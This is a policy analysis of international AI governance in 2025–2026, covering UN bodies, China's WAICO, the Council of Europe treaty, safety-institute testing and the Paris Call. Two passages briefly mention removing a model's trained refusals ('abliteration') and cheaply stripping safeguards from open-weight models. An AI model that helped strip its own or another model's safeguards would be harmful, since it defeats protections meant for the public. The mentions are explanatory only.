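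The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting of up to two days a year. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss topics including safe systems, human rights and open-source models. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must also consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. In that session, members can also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

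### 117 votes to 2

In February 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, submitted 40 names for the panel, and the United States asked for a vote on them. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" a technology she said would decide economic and strategic competition.

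The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China, according to an Associated Press story in The Republic.

The American objection's use of "stifle" seems exaggerated, because a panel that only summarises research cannot regulate anybody. But UN bodies tend to grow, and a government that leads in AI has reason to be wary of a forum where countries with no frontier models can easily outvote it. Still, by opposing the whole panel, the United States gave up some of its influence over how the panel works. Britain was more practical: it voted for the panel and urged the members to publish rules for how they would use evidence and settle disagreements.

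China has two of the 40 seats on the UN's AI panel, and Russia has one. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute. Li (2026), in *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*, reports that Haitao Song heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. The Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, chairs his country's AI ethics commission and is a managing director at Sberbank, a bank majority-owned by the Russian state.

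Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of Neznamov. Its delegate said Neznamov's ties to Russian institutions raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest". The concern is reasonable, but strictly enforcing a conflict-of-interest rule would also remove the members who work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, since those companies would gain or lose from what the panel writes. The two Chinese members and one Russian cannot outvote the other 37, but they could weaken a report if the panel avoids any sentence that a member dislikes, which is why the rules that Britain asked for matter.

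### What came out of Geneva

The panel presented its first report at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel also reported that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

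Those shares leave about 10 per cent for everyone else, which helps to explain what governments wanted from the meeting. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others, including companies and researchers, put safety first. Governments with hardly any AI computing power may well see being left behind as the more immediate danger.

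The co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service put attendance at more than 170 countries and 4,200 people in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. The United States came despite its vote in February, but sent a White House adviser rather than a minister. She spoke about adoption, growth and protecting liberty.

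The meeting's main product was the co-chairs' summary. It covers human rights, the protection of children, the gap between countries with and without AI, and developing countries' wish to build and govern AI as well as use it. Governments did not negotiate the summary, so it does not commit them to anything.

Tanner and colleagues report that specialists at a private meeting later in July disagreed about how well Geneva had gone. Several thought it went fairly well because the scientific report had moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety. Others found the discussion too abstract. Participants also noted that risk categories from the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. If that is right, Chinese officials have used an international scientific text that they were free to ignore, which is a better sign than another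 signature on a declaration. However, those safety reports predate the UN panel's report, so the UN cannot take credit for their use.

### The Russian draft of November 2026

In the autumn Russia proposed a resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue. The draft went to the Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes all 193 members. On 24 November 2026 the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57.

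Russian outlets, including the state-owned Sputnik in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), reported 42 abstentions. The UN's press release gives 47, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The UN figure is more likely to be right because it brings the number of states taking part to 183, the same as in another committee vote that day. The draft won 58 per cent of the yes and no votes, but by the UN's count only 43 per cent of participating states supported it.

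China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar voted for Russia's draft resolution on AI governance, according to *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper, *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay voted against, and Ireland spoke against the draft on behalf of the EU.

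There seemed at first to be little to oppose in the draft, which excludes military AI. *Kommersant*'s *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026) quotes its passage on human rights, which states that governments must respect, protect and promote them throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The Assembly had adopted almost the same wording in the American resolution of 2024. Russia could use this language without conceding anything, for the same reason that China could co-sponsor a resolution containing it, and Western governments had no reason to treat it as a concession.

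Most of the recorded objections concerned procedure. Under the 2025 resolution, the co-chairs sum up each Dialogue, and governments start negotiating common priorities in 2027. Russia drafted a text in which the Assembly would take stock of the first year immediately. Ireland said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process, probably the 2027 review, before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural. Britain pointed out that the text lacked consensus, but this was a weak objection because Britain was one of the countries withholding it.

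Other objections were about content. The American delegate said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. She may have meant its treatment of open-source AI, since RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) lists excessive attention to open-source technology among the complaints Russia faced during the negotiations. Much of China's AI help to developing countries comes through open models, so a UN text praising such models would also have been good publicity for Chinese companies.

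According to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, the draft calls for the transfer of technology, the preservation of cultural and linguistic diversity, and stronger "digital sovereignty". That last term is ambiguous. The Russian government can use it to justify blocking foreign websites and forcing companies to keep data where the security services can reach it. But European politicians also use it when they want to depend less on American cloud companies, and a small country might use it to ask for a say over the systems its hospitals run on. A resolution that endorses the term without defining it lets each government claim the Assembly's support for its own version.

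Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, rejected the procedural explanations. He said Western states had used pretexts to delay important decisions, and that they disliked the priority given to developing countries and the concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. He also said Russia had dropped the most contentious passages and had not meant to split the consensus. His complaint may be partly right, since the United States openly opposed a UN role in AI and better drafting would probably not have won its vote.

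That explanation fits the other opponents much less well. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan had all supported the creation of the panel, and in February America's allies had voted to appoint its members over Washington's objection. Nine months later, they opposed a resolution whose stated purpose was to support the same panel. They still supported scientific advice, but they objected to the terms on which the Assembly would endorse it, and probably also to who had written the text, since European governments were reluctant to give a diplomatic success to a country at war with Ukraine.

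The vote also does not divide neatly into democracies and autocracies. India and Brazil are democracies, and so is Mexico, which voted in favour but asked members to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poor countries lacked secure funding to attend the second Dialogue. Cuba's argument that developing countries need a part in making the rules has wide support among countries that are not close to Russia.

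The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December 2026. The same states sit in both bodies, so the result will probably be similar. Adopting the draft would not oblige anyone to act on AI, and none of the provisions that Russia has publicised deals with dangerous models. The split may do more harm than the resolution does good, because the co-chairs in 2027 will have to seek common ground among delegations that have just been divided over a text about the process.

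### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also set up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A Foreign Ministry official said at the time that it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters.

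The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia also signed. Eight more countries joined shortly afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Some of them probably attended a ceremony on 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed there. Neither the United States nor any of its Western allies is a member.

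WAICO's membership is clearer than its planned work. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation that aims to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Chinese official accounts of the agreement mention no inspections, testing duties or thresholds for dangerous models, and SESEC describes the organisation's leadership and governance as still unsettled. "Safe" is also ambiguous, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security.

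China's firmest offer at the launch was Xi Jinping's promise of 5,000 places in AI courses over five years for people from developing countries, reported in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Split evenly among the 36 other members, that would be about 28 people per country each year, though China has not limited the places to members. The training is useful for a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it does not replace computing power.

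The specialists whom Tanner and colleagues quote described WAICO as more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments, with few senior signatories. The criticism is fair so far, but it came a week after the signing, when no new organisation would have had much to show. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, made a more practical proposal at a UN technology meeting in Geneva the same month. It invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. Shared test methods would be a start on safety cooperation if Western laboratories were willing to use them and the Chinese institute were willing to share results that embarrassed Chinese companies.

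Beijing presents WAICO as an addition to the UN. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) stresses that the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the AI initiative that Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

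China Economic Review reports that the Chinese business magazine *Caixin* saw WAICO as an effort to shape global governance outside the UN system. WAICO is legally outside that system, since it is not a UN agency and the General Assembly has no authority over it. But so is much international cooperation, including Western-led efforts, so this alone does not make WAICO a rival to the UN. Whether it becomes one will depend mainly on the guidelines. If WAICO trains officials and passes on the UN panel's findings, it will fill a gap. If it writes standards that members adopt in place of those from UN bodies, or if China discourages members from negotiating elsewhere, it will compete with the UN, which Beijing says should be the main channel.

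For now, members do not seem to think they have chosen a side. Kazakhstan signed up to WAICO three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Its president told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Indonesia and Brazil have large economies and trade heavily with both America and China, so they too have good reason to avoid choosing between them.

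### The BRICS statement

BRICS is a group of emerging economies whose leaders meet every year. By mid-2025 it included Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. At their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, the leaders agreed on a statement on the global governance of AI. Brazil chaired the summit, and BRICS acts by consensus, so India could have blocked anything it disliked. For these reasons, the statement is not simply a Chinese or Russian text.

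In their statement, the BRICS leaders put the UN at the centre of AI governance and asked for rules that respect national sovereignty and domestic law. Most of the rest is about development, including access to technology, help with capacity-building, open-source cooperation and fair competition. The leaders acknowledged that AI brings risks and called for responsible development, but they set no limits on dangerous capabilities and planned no joint tests. BRICS could not have enforced such measures, because it has no founding treaty, inspectors or permanent secretariat, and its members include countries with serious disputes, such as India and China.

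The statement therefore supports the UN on paper and gives the group's members a common position to argue from there. At least six of the ten, counting Russia, voted for the Russian draft in 2026. On AI, the members share a demand for access and a say in the rules, which India makes as firmly as China does. An American or European diplomat seeking their support for safety tests would have more success offering something on access than asking them to break with Beijing.

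### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, the day before the Second Committee's vote, Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His proposal goes well beyond anything the Assembly has adopted. The scientific panel can describe risks and the Dialogue can discuss them, but neither is responsible for checking what governments or companies do about them.

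A Secretary-General can convene governments and put mild public pressure on them, but he cannot order them to negotiate. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be in office to press the point. The deadline he set falls during the Assembly session that will review the Global Digital Compact, which will give his successor an occasion to take up the idea. The consultations on common priorities in the spring of 2027 could supply some of the text.

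Independent oversight is the hardest part of the proposal. Overseers would need to see unreleased models and records of accidents that companies would prefer to keep private, and governments would worry about which rival might learn from the findings. The specialists in Tanner and colleagues' paper expected little from the Assembly unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on a specific problem, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. Trump had rejected global control of AI at the UN two months before Guterres spoke. China has said it favours a UN role, but it has not offered to let UN experts test an unreleased Chinese model. Until one of the two governments makes such an offer, the other can avoid saying whether it would do the same.

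## Agreements limited to like-minded states

Governments that don't want to wait for the United States and China can make agreements with like-minded states instead. By the end of 2026, such groups had produced a Council of Europe treaty, a network of government testing institutes, and a declaration on advanced AI that Emmanuel Macron launched in Paris. China and Russia take part in none of them.

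### A treaty on rights, with exemptions for security

In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted an AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. According to Data Phoenix, all 46 members took part in drafting the treaty, along with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and several Latin American countries. China did not take part, and the Council had expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine.

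According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the convention covers AI systems from design to retirement. Governments that join must ensure that public bodies, and companies working on their behalf, use AI in ways that respect human rights. They must also protect courts and elections from harmful uses of AI, give people a way to challenge uses that seriously affect their rights, assess risks as a system changes, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights. China co-sponsored a non-binding UN resolution with similar wording in 2024. But a government that uses AI to track dissidents could not comply with the convention without changing how it governs.

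Article 3 then exempts much of what worries safety researchers. Members need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, as long as these respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all, nor most research on systems not yet in use. An intelligence agency's hacking model would probably be exempt, and so might a dangerous model that a company was still testing. Each government may also choose whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies or address their risks in some other way. The EU filed a declaration on this point when it ratified, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Even without China and Russia in the negotiations, governments would not accept binding rules for their own security services.

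Ten parties, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU, signed the convention at the opening ceremony in September 2024, Irish Tech News reported. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). A signature does not bind a government until it ratifies. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified, at least three of which must be Council members. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, but its ratification counts only towards the five because the EU is not a Council member. At the end of June the Dutch Treaty Database still showed no date for the convention to take effect for the EU.

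Countries elsewhere can apply to join once the agreement is in force, but they need an invitation and the consent of the existing parties. China therefore could not join by its own decision alone.

### Ten institutes and three joint tests

The network of AI safety institutes that governments planned in Seoul began work in November 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, but it does not belong to the network.

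The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first exercise in October and November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The aim was to learn why two competent laboratories might get different results from the same model, which governments will need to know before they can agree that a model has crossed a threshold. According to the network, the institutes' experts met weekly and recorded every choice that could affect a score, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and where to cut off long ones. They also ran the tests on two software platforms to see whether the tools could work together. They used public sets of school-level maths problems, reading comprehension questions and general knowledge questions in several languages, none of which measures whether a model is dangerous.

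The later exercises dealt more directly with safety. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and every other member except the United States is listed as a participant. The third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

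In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. By then the United States had also renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network's new name was probably more acceptable to the Trump administration. Work continued under the new name, and in July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) published a guide to good practice for outside evaluators, intended for governments and businesses "in the Network and outside of it".

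### The Paris Call

Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is more of a club in practice than its rules require. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments on the first day (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and describes the text as open to others. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Nothing in the text excludes China. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that neither the United States nor China signed.

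Companies signed alongside the governments, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, whose own government had not signed. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

The signatories name the same dangers as the ministers in Seoul and add cyberattacks. They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with the non-sensitive results published in a standard format. Developers promise to be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The text also mentions "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. The technique matters most for open-weight models because users can alter them freely.

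The wording is weaker where the promises would require concessions. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On sharing alerts about serious incidents, the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French and Dutch copies call for urgent results in "verification", but the Canadian copy omits the word. No signatory has said who would verify what. According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak. It has no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

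Bahrain's signature also shows how loosely the phrase "like-minded" fits. Bahrain is a monarchy that imprisons its critics and hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. Its governance values are much further from Norway's than India's are. Members of these groups often share an alignment with the West more than a view about free speech.

### The argument for leaving rivals out

Even so, the argument for working without China and Russia is strong, and it does not rest on disliking their governments.

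Testing is most useful when the testers get access to a model before its release and learn what its developer already knows about its weaknesses. In November and December 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on these terms. It is very hard to imagine either company giving Chinese officials the same access, or a Chinese company giving it to Americans. Britain is not planning to use what it learns against the United States, so the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe hardly arises between such allies, and they can inspect far more.

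Sharing safety work with a rival can also help it build weapons. To test whether a model helps people make a pathogen, experts must agree on which steps most amateurs fail at, and that list would be useful to a weapons programme. According to Ken Alibek, a former Soviet bioweapons official, the Soviet Union obtained the strain for its smallpox weapon through a joint health project.

Another argument for limiting agreements to like-minded states is that membership confers legitimacy. A government that sits on the panel that defines "safe AI" can tell its citizens that its censorship meets international standards. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, treat Beijing's AI diplomacy as a campaign that threatens the American position, and point to a Chinese vice-minister's appearance at a UN meeting in May 2026. Every forum that includes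 China gives Beijing another platform for that campaign.

The most ambitious version of the argument is about bargaining. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" in which democracies would win a clear lead in powerful AI by securing their supply chains, building quickly and denying chips to their adversaries. They would use the lead to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported them. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become increasingly isolated, until they too would do better by taking the offer than by competing.

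History offers some support. In 1979 NATO decided to station new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about them. When the missiles began to arrive in 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out, but Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in 1987. Without the new missiles, the Soviet Union would have had less reason to give up its own.

Amodei has kept to the strategy since. In an interview with Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, he said he wanted a lead because he still feared a race. If the United States and China were level at every stage, he argued, each would have reason to keep pushing the technology, and nothing would hold them back. Anthropic (2026) hoped that democracies could secure "a commanding lead by 2028" through export controls, the export of American AI and measures against distillation (training one model on another's answers). Such measures would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese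 competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, adds a limit on what democracies may do with the lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes him as favouring AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". His worries include mass surveillance and personalised propaganda. He remains sceptical of most cooperation with adversaries but sees biological weapons as a possible exception, since dictators do not want mass bioterrorism either.

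### Whether a lead would buy safety

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the whole plan is "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests", whatever one thinks of China. Nobody yet knows how to control an AI system that outperforms people at everything, so in his view the country that wins the race loses control of what it has built. Much therefore depends on whether the leader would use its lead to work on safety. Amodei gave some reason to doubt this when he told Schneider that three to five American companies were at or near the frontier. A lead over China does not stop those companies from racing one another. Only the US government could stop them, and in 2026 it was arguing against regulation.

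The comparison with NATO's missiles also fails when it comes to the final agreement. The Soviet Union accepted the INF Treaty because both sides gave up the same weapons. In the entente, the democracies would keep their lead, and China would have to trust them not to use it. In the repeated game described earlier, a government that expects to lose permanently has little reason to keep any pact. Chinese leaders who took Amodei's essay seriously might well decide to catch up whatever the consequences.

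### Chinese models inside American companies

A coalition can use its lead in AI as a bargaining chip only if it has one. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published an investigation into Chinese open-weight models and warned that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). That September an American developer had reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for attacking software on its own. The developer rated its ability as comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu's model is free to download, and removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

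American companies already depend on Chinese AI models, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) details. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on each, and thought one of them would take six months to replace. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding product Cursor, on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. This became public only after an outside developer recognised the base model.

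Both supporters and opponents of exclusion can use this report. Supporters can cite its description of a rival that, according to federal investigators, copied American models through fraudulent accounts, and whose army has asked for some of the same model families that American companies use. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, require lists of the models inside a product, and build American open-weight alternatives. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who thinks companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money unless someone stops them. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) had already called the inquiry politically driven and warned of higher costs for American firms.

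Supporters of inclusion can cite the same facts to question which risks a club of like-minded states would contain. A purchasing ban protects the American government's own systems, but it does not stop a criminal from downloading the model. The chairmen's own example is from South Korea, a member of the institutes' network, where an attacker broke into several large financial institutions in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korea and its partners could not have prevented these break-ins by agreeing on how to test American models.

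An American open-weight alternative would end the dependence on Chinese suppliers, but users could strip its safeguards just as easily. The chairmen worry mainly about dependence and espionage, and their remedies address those problems better than they address misuse.

Allies can test Chinese open-weight models without asking Beijing, since anyone can download them. The American think tank CNAS (2026) proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and that the State Department hold monthly meetings with core allies to share what they know. This needs no treaty and gives China nothing. But the testing starts after release, when nobody can recall the model. Getting a dangerous model fixed or held back before release requires influence over its developer, and China's government is better placed than any other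 to exert it.

### Rival bodies and quarrelling friends

Critics also warn that excluded states build their own institutions, but exclusion can't be the main reason China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. China had a seat at all four summits and a vote at the UN when it did so. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Kynge, 2026) connects the organisation to Beijing's wish to set the rules as its models catch up, and a government with China's ambitions would probably want one whatever the West did. Exclusion may matter more to countries such as Indonesia and Kazakhstan, which could join Western groups, Chinese ones or both, and will notice who invites them.

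Disagreement among like-minded states is a harder problem for the clubs. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025, took no part in the network's second test, and did not sign the Paris Call in 2026, though most of the strongest models from the companies that signed it are American. It signed the Council of Europe convention under Joe Biden, but ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, and an administration that rejects global rules is unlikely to seek it. A coalition of democracies without the United States would have almost no lead in AI to bargain with. The French company Mistral and the American company Hugging Face both signed the Paris Call, but they also have commercial reasons to resist the limits on open models that some safety researchers want.

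### What the clubs have delivered

Through the institutes, officials from several governments have tested the same model and compared results, which neither the summits nor the UN has done. The Council of Europe has written a treaty that would bind its members on human rights, which China and Russia would never have accepted in that form. Three of the leading American companies have promised shutdown mechanisms through the Paris Call. None of the three groups has limited what anyone may build.

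Little of this work depended on secrecy. The first joint test used a public model and public questions, so a Chinese institute could have joined without learning anything that wasn't already public. The guide for evaluators is also public. The network probably got results because it was small and technical, and its members had laboratories and a shared task, none of which requires shared values. However, the American and British institutes got access to unreleased models through trust between allies, and a wider group would almost certainly have lost that access.

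Limited membership is most clearly a problem for incident alerts. If a Chinese open-weight model started helping people attack hospitals, an alert under the Paris Call would reach Canada and Norway but not China. The British government seems to recognise this problem. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), it wants to take international AI norms in 2027 to the G20, which includes China, Russia and the United States.

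## Military AI at the United Nations

The Council of Europe's convention and the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI leave out military uses. Governments discuss those in separate UN meetings, mostly in Geneva, in which Russia and China take part by right. The topic they have discussed longest there is autonomous weapons. In November 2026, after 13 years of talks on these weapons, governments agreed to continue for two more years.

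An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) adds that the weapon does this by processing data from its sensors, so the person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit. A drone sent to search an area and dive at anything resembling a tank is an autonomous weapon, while a drone whose pilot watches a video feed and fires the missile is not. Some cases fall in between, such as a piloted drone whose software finishes the attack if jamming cuts the radio link.

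These cases help to explain why people disagree about how common autonomous weapons are. The International Committee of the Red Cross paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* calls them "already a reality". NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the drones that kill civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with people still controlling them from a distance.

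### A convention that any member can stop

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention mostly sets out procedure. Its restrictions are in five protocols, on subjects such as mines and incendiary weapons, and parties can add more. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out.

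Members can reach agreement under the consensus rule. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, with the United States, Russia and China all taking part. The ban has no inspectors, yet armies have largely kept to it. However, few armies had such lasers and none depended on them.

The General Assembly has also voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
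|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The 2024 resolution created a new UN forum on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. The figures for 2025 come from the official record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules* (2026), a digest of press coverage, reports that the latest resolution called for negotiations. It gives the vote totals but not how each country voted. The October vote was probably in the First Committee, the disarmament committee that includes all UN members, because the full Assembly voted on the subject in December in each earlier year.

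Russia voted against the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The United States voted for the first two, under Joe Biden, and against the third, under Donald Trump. India voted against in 2023 and abstained in 2024. China abstained in 2023.

Russia and India explained their 2023 votes by saying that the subject belonged in the CCW and that a second forum would duplicate its work. That objection is reasonable from a government that wants the CCW to succeed, but it is harder to accept from Russia, which has since used the CCW's rules to block negotiations among its members.

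### Resolutions on military AI and nuclear command

Armies use AI in autonomous weapons, but also to choose targets for human crews, plan supplies and sort intelligence. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution that the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed on all military uses of AI. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against.

Governments met in Geneva in 2026 and considered responses to these uses, including a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people (Arms Control Association, 2026). They reached no consensus, and Russia opposed any binding measure. Exchanges of information would be a confidence-building measure, like the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea.

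In autumn 2025 Mexico and other states proposed a resolution on the risk that AI in nuclear command systems could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. The First Committee adopted it (NHK, *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*, 2025), and the full General Assembly did the same in December. The resolution calls on governments to pursue common understandings and confidence-building measures to keep nuclear command, control and communications systems under human control (text reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

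The United States and Russia both voted against the resolution. The United States had promised in 2022, together with Britain and France, to keep humans in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, so it can't have voted no because it wanted machines to launch missiles. The resolution's call for human control applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and nuclear-armed governments often vote against resolutions that tie their arsenals to that goal. They may also have disliked the reference to command systems as a whole, which goes beyond the launch decision to all the software that detects missiles and passes on warnings.

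Votes have become common in this committee. According to the United Nations, it adopted 63 drafts in the same session, and delegations insisted on a recorded vote on 49 of them.

### What governments brought to the review conference

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. An expert group finished its preparatory work in September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the group's text, which all 128 parties accepted, as a definition of the weapons and a first step towards treaty talks. By then 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, supported starting negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

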